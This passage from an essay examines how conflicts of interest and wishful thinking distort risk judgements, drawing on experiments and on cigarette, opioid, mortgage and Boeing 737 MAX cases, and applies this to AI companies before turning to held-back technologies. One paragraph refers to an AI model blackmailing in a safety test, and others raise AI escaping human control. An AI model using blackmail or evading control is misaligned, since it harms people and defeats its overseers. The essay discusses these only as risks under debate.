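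In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Most admitted that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by $0.13 million, but their figure was $4.2 million below the professors'. In another experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25 per cent were. These results fit the theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), according to which professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

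How the agents were paid made no clear difference to their bias. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gain, and some whatever future business the client chose to give them. Agents on the flat fee were biased too, although they earned nothing extra by favouring their client. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a client mattered more than money. However, with only about nine agents for each combination of pay and side, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

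If this is right, a flat salary would improve a chief executive's judgement less than one might hope. The executive would still answer to investors and staff, and would still have spent years arguing the company's case.

### Wishful thinking about threats

Those experiments concern the value of a company or a legal claim. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge a threat to themselves. Participants saw one of two patterns on a screen, such as stripes tilted left or right, and had to say which it was. One pattern meant a one in three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money in the next few seconds. Their answer did not affect that chance, and a correct answer earned a bonus, so they had good reason to answer correctly.

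Participants were nonetheless worse at recognising the pattern that threatened them. Across four experiments, they identified it 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for the harmless pattern. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the threat reduced their advantage over chance by almost a third.

| Task | Participants | Threat | Bonus for a correct answer | Loss of accuracy under threat |
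|---|---|---|---|---|
| One striped pattern, in a laboratory | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points |
| One striped pattern, online | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points |
| Eight striped patterns in a row, online | 426 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points |
| Red and blue dots, online | 407 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points |

Engelmann and colleagues compared these results with a simple model of self-deception. A person who believes that the threat is absent feels less anxious but is more likely to miss the bonus, and also has to make a mental effort to ignore what they saw. The best compromise gives this amount of wishful thinking:

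*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

Here σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating harm, *q* is the chance of harm if the threatening pattern appeared, and *Z* is how bad the harm would be. *M* is the bonus for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. The model therefore predicts more wishful thinking when the harm is larger, the bonus is smaller or the evidence is less clear.

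The results clearly supported only the prediction about evidence. In all four experiments, the harder the patterns were to tell apart, the more the threat distorted people's answers. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but increased wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. In the three striped-pattern experiments, bonuses up to 200 times as large didn't reduce wishful thinking, although participants took longer and said they concentrated harder.

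Larger bonuses did help some people in the dot task. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of the dots were red or blue, and they could count them. In an earlier version of the study, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) found that about 40 per cent of participants counted more often when the bonus was higher. Only those participants became more accurate and less wishful. Rewarding accuracy seems to work when it leads people to gather better evidence. An AI company that wants honest judgements might therefore gain more by paying for further tests than by rewarding executives for being right.

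A fifth experiment, with 600 participants, presented the same kind of money as either a loss or a gain. People showed wishful thinking about losses but leaned slightly towards pessimism about gains, which fits poorly with the idea of a glittering prize. Earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking about gains had produced mixed results. The hope of winning money may therefore not be enough to make people see what they want to see.

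But people in AI companies also have things to fear. After a stock market listing, a warning sign threatens wealth they already own. The danger itself is frightening too, and someone who can't bear the thought that their work might kill people has a motive to doubt the danger even if they earn nothing from the work.

People also differed a good deal in how wishful they were. Those who were wishful in one half of the trials tended to be wishful in the other half, and some participants consistently erred towards pessimism. Who runs a company may therefore matter as much as how it pays them.

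### Larger stakes and lying

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) combined 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries to test whether larger rewards produce more lies, as they should if people simply say whatever pays best. In a typical study, people roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

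The average score was 0.234 on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what people would earn if everyone claimed the top prize. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The most that a person could earn by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within them. On the higher estimate, an extra $50 would raise the score by 0.15, which isn't trivial, but the two estimates have opposite signs.

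When people do lie, they often try to look honest. With a six-sided die, groups report too many fives as well as sixes. Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants, some of whom drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. Raising the share of winning draws from 10 to 60 per cent made a claim to have won look less suspicious, and the share of people who lied about losing rose by almost 30 percentage points. People lied less when the experimenters could check the draw afterwards. Abeler and colleagues conclude that most people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

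### Room for interpretation

These findings are consistent if people are reluctant to lie but find it easy to deceive themselves when the evidence is unclear. Someone who rolls a four knows it is a four and can claim a six only by lying, but an auditor applying a vague rule can reach the answer that suits the client and still feel honest.

Evidence about the dangers of AI leaves a lot of room for convenient interpretations. Readers may reasonably see Claude's blackmail test as a sign of what such systems will do once they have real power, or as a contrived result of a contrived scenario. A leader can therefore choose the more convenient view without hiding anything. It would be much harder to explain away a case in which a model had blackmailed a real customer.

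More work would reduce some of this uncertainty, as in the dot task. A company can find out whether its classifiers block a particular request for help with a weapon by trying many versions of it. But no amount of effort can establish today whether the chance of a catastrophe in ten years is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, so rewarding accuracy will do little to correct bias in such estimates. The same uncertainty also lets people exaggerate the danger. A researcher whose career depends on finding dangers has a motive to favour the alarming reading, and the experiments give no reason to think that such researchers are immune to bias.

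### From a few dollars to billions

Experiments can't test how people judge risks when $20 billion is at stake. In the studies of lying, participants could gain at most $50, and Moore's agents gave up only a chance at $3. Within these ranges, a small stake or a role alone was enough to create a bias, and raising the stake added little. We can't safely assume that this pattern holds for sums as large as a founder's fortune. Money on that scale could buy power and fame, which might tempt someone who would never lie for $50. But another billion may matter little to a founder who is already rich.

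Experimenters assign roles at random, so they know that the role caused the bias. Founders choose their role, and someone may start an AI company because they already think the danger is manageable, in which case the money didn't cause the belief. Evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a study of whether bankers bought houses for themselves at the height of the housing boom, involves sums and careers closer to those at stake in AI.

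### How denial spreads inside an organisation

A company's board, safety team or lawyers may correct its chief executive's wishful thinking, or they may come to share it. The economist Roland Bénabou's 2013 paper *Groupthink* models how such thinking spreads. In the model, people work on a joint project and receive a warning that it is going badly. Each can face the news or push it out of mind, and their colleagues' choices affect how painful it is to face.

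Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manager will lose 2 if colleagues act on the warning and 10 if they ignore it. Knowing about the loss in advance causes worry that is half as bad as the loss itself, which adds 1 or 5. A manager who denies the warning avoids the worry but makes worse decisions and loses another 3.

Denial does the manager 3 units of harm in either case. If the colleagues act on the warning, denial spares the manager only 1 unit of worry, so the manager faces the facts. If they ignore it, denial spares the manager 5 units, so the manager joins them. The same people with the same evidence can therefore end up as a realistic company or a deluded one. Bénabou calls the deluded case "mutually assured delusion". It arises only when colleagues' denial makes things worse for everyone else, because otherwise the manager would have no extra worry to escape.

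The model also implies that denial spreads mainly from leaders to staff, because a chief executive's mistakes harm the staff more than the staff's mistakes harm the chief executive. In calm times, everyone may want a rule that protects people who bring bad news. But once a group is in denial, such people threaten its members' peace of mind, which gives the members a reason to silence them.

An employee who can sell their shares and leave has less to fear from their colleagues' mistakes, and so less reason to join in the denial. But leaving the company would not make them any safer from a danger to all humanity. By Bénabou's logic, the warnings that matter most would then be the hardest to face. This is still a theory, and such worry is hard to measure in a real company.

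Experiments in which people play AI developers resemble the rivalry between companies more closely. But in the race game described earlier, researchers cannot tell from the choices alone whether players who fell behind misjudged the danger or knowingly accepted it. Paying players for accurate private estimates of the risk, as Moore and colleagues paid their agents, would help distinguish these explanations.

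## Industries that played down known dangers

In a CBS "60 Minutes" interview broadcast in November 2025, Amodei warned that AI companies had to be open about the risks of their products, or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, where "they knew there were dangers, and they didn't talk about them". By September 2026 he was accusing the industry, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

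Critics of the AI companies use the same comparison. In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as many industries did before them. She objects partly to myths that make computers seem more intelligent than they are, so she and Amodei accuse the industry of rather different lies. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) applies the comparison to court cases over harm to chatbot users.

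All these versions assume that the companies know the truth and hide it. The experiments on motivated reasoning suggest that people with money at stake may instead sincerely misjudge the danger. Four well-documented cases show both concealment and sincere misjudgment, and in some of them the two are hard to tell apart.

### Cigarettes

By 1953 the cigarette companies had good evidence that their product caused cancer. That February Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In December, after scientists reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main companies met at a New York hotel to plan a response. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promising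 money for research. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 seven tobacco chief executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Outside scientists had been warning about cigarettes since 1950. The best-known insider to do so was Jeffrey Wigand, a former chief scientist at Brown & Williamson. Glantz (2025) writes in *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems* that the "60 Minutes" producer Lowell Bergman met Wigand in early 1993 and asked for his help understanding secret documents from another tobacco company, Philip Morris. Wigand later agreed to an interview, but CBS held it back in 1995. In Iowa PBS's *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*, the programme's presenter recalls that the network's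 lawyer feared a lawsuit for $10 billion to $15 billion. Under Kentucky law, CBS would have had to put up a tenth of that sum to appeal. The network was also negotiating its own sale to Westinghouse, which would not have wanted to inherit such a lawsuit. CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996, after a newspaper had published Wigand's testimony. The tobacco companies' wealth had therefore delayed a warning from people who earned nothing from cigarettes.

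Lawsuits and leaked documents ended the tobacco industry's denials about smoking. States began suing in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies and the one with the least profit to protect, broke with the others in 1997 by admitting that smoking was addictive and caused cancer and by handing over documents. The other major companies settled with 46 states in 1998.

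The federal government sued the following year. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had committed fraud under a law written for organised crime. SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco* summarises her finding that they had known for at least fifty years that smoking caused disease. According to the headings reproduced in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*, the companies still did not admit this in 2005 and had suppressed their own research on nicotine. She attributed their conduct to a "single-minded focus on their financial success", as quoted in CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*.

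Tobacco is the clearest case of concealment, because the companies' private documents contradict their public statements. Even so, it is hard to prove what any one person believed. The Justice Department investigated the seven chief executives for perjury but brought no charges. They had testified about their beliefs, so a prosecutor would have had to show that they did not believe what they said.

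### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in 1996. The claim that the drug was less addictive and harder to abuse than its rivals helped annual sales grow from $48 million that year to about $1.1 billion in 2000. Sales representatives told doctors that addicts would struggle to extract the active ingredient for injection. Purdue's own study had found that someone could crush a tablet, stir it into water and draw off about 68 per cent of the ingredient through cotton. The company accepted these facts when it pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading marketing.

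Doctors and prosecutors in the places hit first had been complaining for years. Art Van Zee, a doctor in a Virginia mining district, wrote to Purdue in 2000 and later petitioned to have OxyContin withdrawn. The federal government also had a database of every opioid pill shipped to a pharmacy. Davis Vanguard's *Lawsuits Expose Hidden Risks and Profit-Driven Practices in Pharmaceutical Industry* (2026) reports that the database recorded 76 billion pills, including millions of doses sent to small towns, and that the public saw the data only after lawsuits forced its release. The article quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who says lawsuits have an "information-forcing function".

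Purdue's aggressive marketing continued after the guilty plea, but the plea led its owners, the Sackler family, to increase their withdrawals from about 15 per cent of revenue a year to 70 per cent, according to Bivens in *The Villainous Marketing of Purdue Pharma*. He quotes the US Supreme Court, which called this a "milking program" that removed about $11 billion, or three-quarters of the company's assets, over a decade. The owners would have had little reason to empty the company if they had expected it to stay out of trouble. They also deliberately made Purdue "judgment-proof" by withdrawing the money.

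Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Bivens, an emergency doctor and critic of the company, puts the final deal at $7 billion, with $3,500 to $16,000 for each person who qualifies. In CBS News' *Statement of Purdue Pharma to 60 Minutes* (2025), Purdue said the settlement would compensate victims and deliver overdose medicines. Most of the money comes from the Sacklers, who deny wrongdoing and have up to 15 years to pay. Much of the $11 billion went to taxes, so they may have to return a large part of what they kept. They would not have had to return it if the courts had stopped at the 2007 penalty.

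### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before 2008, American banks bought home loans, bundled them and sold investors the right to the repayments. Many of the loans went to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Banks hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans. Clayton later told the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that 28 per cent of the loans it checked between January 2006 and June 2007 did not meet the required standards. The banks accepted 39 per cent of these loans anyway, usually without telling investors.

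Some insiders objected. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, found in 2006 that about 60 per cent of the loans in one large programme did not meet the bank's own rules. He warned his managers repeatedly, and in November 2007 he wrote to the bank's most senior figures. By his account, Citigroup cut his staff from 220 people to two. In July 2007 the bank's chief executive, Charles Prince, had told a reporter that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He meant that a bank that stopped lending would lose business to those that carried on.

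In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested whether bankers knew a crash was coming and took their bonuses while they could. They traced the personal house purchases and sales of 400 managers who had attended a 2006 conference on mortgage securities and similar assets. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover house building and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold houses, rented or at least avoided buying.

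They did none of these things on average. Between 2004 and 2006 they were more likely than the others to buy a second home or move to a bigger one, and their investments in housing did worse. Large bonuses may have encouraged them to buy, but stock analysts at the same kinds of firm also earned large bonuses. Buying a house works much like the laboratory bonus for an accurate private estimate, but with far more money at stake. Their purchases suggest that these managers sincerely believed in the housing market.

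But the study covers middle managers and may not describe the people at the top. The evidence on chief executives is mixed. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that bank chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis and lost large sums, as one would expect if they had not foreseen it. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had by then taken out a combined total of about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales. Executives who had already taken out that much could accept a serious risk of losing the rest.

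Someone at a bank who believed house prices would rise could know that a loan broke the rules, hide this from investors, and still sincerely expect no harm, because the house would soon be worth more than the debt. That belief probably made people more comfortable with the deception. Clayton's figures suggest that banks concealed bad loans, and the house purchases suggest that people at the banks were honestly wrong about the market as a whole.

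House prices stopped rising in 2006, and mortgage defaults followed. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. The commission estimated that American households lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling plane with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer than updating its 737. In 2011 American Airlines, a loyal customer, told Boeing it was about to place a very large order with Airbus. Within weeks Boeing dropped the new design and offered the 1960s-era 737 with new engines.

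The engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it back down. In its final form, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and it could act repeatedly if that sensor failed.

Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the new plane without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Boeing therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and the pilots' manual did not describe the system.

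According to a 2020 report by the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within about four seconds.

In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, found in a simulator that the flight-control software MCAS worked at much lower speeds than he had thought. He had already asked regulators to leave it out of the manual. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. If his message is accurate, the engineers who had changed the software had not told him, so Boeing misled its regulator through someone who believed what he was saying. A company can therefore hide a danger even if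 no single person both knows about it and lies.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Within weeks, an analysis by the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Boeing began working on a fix while the planes kept flying. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

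Of these cases, the 737 MAX shows the effect of rivalry most clearly. Boeing cared less about the value of the whole market than about what it would lose by arriving years after Airbus, as the race models would predict. Most of the decisions that followed look like motivated reasoning under a deadline. Boeing's engineers also learned in 2017 that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes. The company kept this from regulators and airlines until after the first crash, which is harder to excuse.

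### The penalties beside the profits

| Case | Penalty | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | $206 billion over 25 years, under the 1998 settlement | $280 billion that the government later tried to recover as the proceeds of fraud |
| Purdue Pharma | $634.5 million in 2007, including $34.5 million from three executives | About $11 billion that the owners withdrew over the next decade |
| Mortgage securities | $13 billion from JPMorgan Chase in 2013 | The bank's profit of $17.9 billion that year |
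| 737 MAX | $2.5 billion in 2021, of which $243.6 million was a fine | About $20 billion in costs from the grounding |

Smokers paid most of the largest penalty, because the leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack right after the 1998 settlement and addicted customers kept buying. In the federal case, an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only measures against future fraud, so Kessler could not take past profits. She ordered the companies to publish corrections. They appealed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The corrections ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, more than sixty years after the advertisement that said cigarettes were harmless.

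JPMorgan's penalty also came late, and the wrong people paid part of it. Much of the penalty concerned securities sold by Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, two failing firms that JPMorgan had bought in 2008. JPMorgan's shareholders paid for it, while the people who had earned bonuses on those securities kept their bonuses.

Davis Vanguard cites a wider comparison by Drugwatch, a website sponsored by law firms. Drugwatch counted $62 billion in fines on drug makers between 1991 and 2021, against $1.9 trillion in profit, or $1 for every $31. That ratio cannot show whether breaking the law was profitable, because it includes profits from drugs sold honestly. Answering that would require knowing the extra profit from the misconduct and the chance of getting caught. The Purdue figures come closer to an answer. The 2007 penalty was about 6 per cent of what the family later withdrew, and few owners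 would change course over a penalty that small.

These cases give only partial support to the view that markets reward safety. Boeing's lost sales and compensation cost it roughly eighty times the fine, and Lehman's shareholders lost everything. But Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton calculated that tobacco was the best-performing American industry for shareholders between 1900 and 2014. Markets seem to punish harm that is sudden and easy to trace. A plane crash makes the news the same day and everyone knows who built the plane, whereas lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette, in a customer who finds it hard to stop buying. Some AI failures would be sudden and easy to trace, but others, such as a slow loss of human control over important decisions, would not. Boeing's losses also came only after 346 people had died, and the prospect of such losses had not made the company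 careful enough.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The lawsuits Stan describes are the closest match to tobacco. Florida has sued OpenAI, and the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims against it. Courts have refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defense. These cases concern harm to customers that has already happened. A company could have measured such harm and kept the results to itself, and a lawsuit could force it to hand them over.

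The comparison with tobacco is harder to apply to the gravest dangers of AI. By 1964 researchers could count the deaths from smoking, so a company that denied them was contradicting a measurement, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is a forecast. If an AI company puts that chance at 1 per cent when others say 10, one would need evidence that its leaders privately believed the higher figure to show concealment. Amodei makes a similar distinction in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Answering the charge that Anthropic's approach is "safety theater", he says that some of its claims "can be verified now" and that others depend on the future.

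AI also differs from tobacco in who would suffer. A tobacco executive could avoid the harm by not smoking, but an AI system that escaped human control might kill its makers along with everyone else. This ought to make them more careful than the tobacco companies were, though the mortgage case gives reason for doubt. Many bankers shared in the losses, and their own exposure didn't help them see the danger.

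Repeating the study of house purchases for AI would be useful but difficult. A banker who foresaw the crash could profit by selling a house, but someone who expects extinction has no financial reason to sell their shares, because no investment pays off if everyone dies. The sacrifices people make to speak or leave may be more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions too. These sacrifices are good evidence that both men were sincere. Colleagues who stayed may disagree with them about the danger, or may think they can reduce it from inside.

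Some people may also agree about the danger and carry on regardless. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, recounts a journalist's conversation with a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how he could go on building it, he answered, "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car". Unlike the bankers, who bought houses because they saw no crash coming, he acknowledged a much worse danger. One anecdote shows only that such people exist, but it fits Grace's argument that someone can knowingly accept a risk to everybody in return for a private reward.

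AI companies differ most obviously from tobacco companies in publishing the kind of warnings that tobacco companies hid. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten argues that this can't be a sales trick, because the leaders held such views before they had companies to promote, and because researchers outside the companies are just as worried. It cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which over half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or more. Ethics Unwrapped gives the share as "more than a third". Both can be right, because the survey worded the question in several ways and the share ranged from 38 to 51 per cent. On either figure, the AI companies' public position is close to that of many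 independent scientists, whereas tobacco companies spent decades contradicting independent scientists.

Philip Morris was accused of playing down the dangers of cigarettes, whereas some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks one of Anthropic's warnings was meant to sway legislators.

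A company can publish a warning and behave no more cautiously. US law required a warning on every cigarette packet from 1966, and the companies then argued in court that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning of AI-driven cyberattacks. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complains that the industry spent years fighting regulation and now wants governments to pay for the defence. It is fair to ask any company that signed whether this is true of it, though the signatories have not all taken the same position on regulation.

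Warnings can also change with the market. In early 2025, Ethics Unwrapped observed that most AI companies had stopped talking about dangers and started promoting benefits. By autumn 2026, their leaders were issuing starker warnings than ever. A company may also warn about the future in general terms while staying silent about a particular fault in a product it already sells. The tobacco and Boeing cases give reason to look for such silence.

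These differences make tobacco a poor guide to how AI companies might fail on the gravest risks. The mortgage and 737 MAX cases seem closer. In both, the evidence allowed convenient assumptions, companies were trying to keep up with rivals, and decision-makers did not all have the same information. Laws against fraud would have covered only part of what went wrong.

### What such cases cannot show

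These four cases are famous because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies put profit ahead of caution. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive a serious warning about a product, and ten of those that ignore it each cause a disaster. A historian who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning behind all ten, whether 100 companies ignored their warnings or 900 did.

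Large companies receive a steady flow of internal complaints, many of which turn out to be mistaken or minor. After a disaster, investigators search the files for the ones that seem to predict it. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged his superiors to halt production, and people often cite him as having predicted the disaster. He was worried about exhausted workers and poor workmanship, while official investigators put much of the blame on MCAS, the flight-control software. He may well have been right about the factory, but halting production would not necessarily have led Boeing to the software fault.

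To estimate how often companies ignore warnings, researchers would need to follow every warning, including those that led to a quiet recall or a cancelled product. Few companies would open their files for this. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a way round a similar problem in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who examined their books with unusual suspicion. Dyck and his colleagues compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, and estimated that normally only about a third of frauds are discovered. On that basis, about 10 per cent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

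The estimate covers false accounts, not dangerous products, and it assumes that Andersen's former clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If it is roughly right, misconduct is much more common than the scandals suggest, though most large companies do not falsify their accounts in any one year. The estimate also leaves out sincere error, which no auditor looks for. Studying valuable technologies that people chose to hold back would correct some of the bias towards disasters, but picking those cases because they ended in restraint is also choosing by outcome.

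## Valuable technologies that were held back

### Looking for resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI and earlier technologies develop, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which people could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. For each promising case, they work out how much value people gave up and what stopped them.

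AI Impacts had investigated three cases by October 2023, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them with rough values. Countries that restricted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. For Covid-19 alone, the same range applies to challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

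These figures measure the benefit to society, and the people making the decision would have received only part of it. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that restraint always fails when trillions of dollars are at stake. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) gives the example of Covid vaccines. Having them two months earlier could have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have sold about as many doses either way. He says it is unclear whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and he considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

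It is also hard to tell restraint from neglect. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was then killing about 300,000 Americans a year, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. Grace takes this as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people assume. It also means that some technologies that appear to have been resisted may have lacked an investor.

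Grace's list of technologies slowed by caution includes early recombinant DNA research, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. AI Impacts names the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a plausible case that it has not investigated.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to some bacterial genes. A colleague worried that tumour genes might end up in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so Berg put off the next step. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments they thought most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or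 more resistant to drugs.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment based on estimated risk, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The statement also called for using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and it deferred a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

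Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many had objected to it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, these rules worked too, because the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could cut off funding to anyone who broke them. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

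The pause cost little money. The Asilomar statement noted that the technique had no practical application yet, although Stanford had applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause. Products made under that patent eventually earned about $35 billion in sales over about twenty years, or $1.75 billion a year. If the pause delayed all of them by its full seven months, it postponed about $1 billion in sales. Nobody lost those sales to a rival, because the rivals had paused too.

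The race to make human insulin a few years later was a harder test of restraint because there was a product to sell. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for genes that the NIH had not yet certified. When this came to light within the university, the team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1978 a Harvard group did its experiment at a military laboratory in England to satisfy the strictest containment rules. The biotechnology company Genentech won the race with synthetic genes, which those rules did not cover. People still mostly kept to the rules, but a rule that slowed one team more than another could decide who won.

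Berg doubts that a second Asilomar could settle today's disputes over issues such as changing genes that children inherit. He thinks economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict now stand in the way of consensus. The scientists at Asilomar reached consensus in 1975, before any organised opposition had formed.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the response of DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but campaigned against regulation in the meantime. Several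 large consumer companies dropped CFCs from their sprays anyway, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. This left American producers with too much capacity and low profit margins.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont supported international limits the following year. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont accepted this as better than stricter rules at home, but Grist (2011) recounts that it and other American firms kept protesting until early 1988 that the alternatives were unproven. That March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought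 the date forward in 1992.

According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading alternative to CFCs, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. This gives some support to the common claim that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because DuPont already had a substitute. But Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, notes that manufacturers abandoned this research around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no law would have made customers pay the difference.

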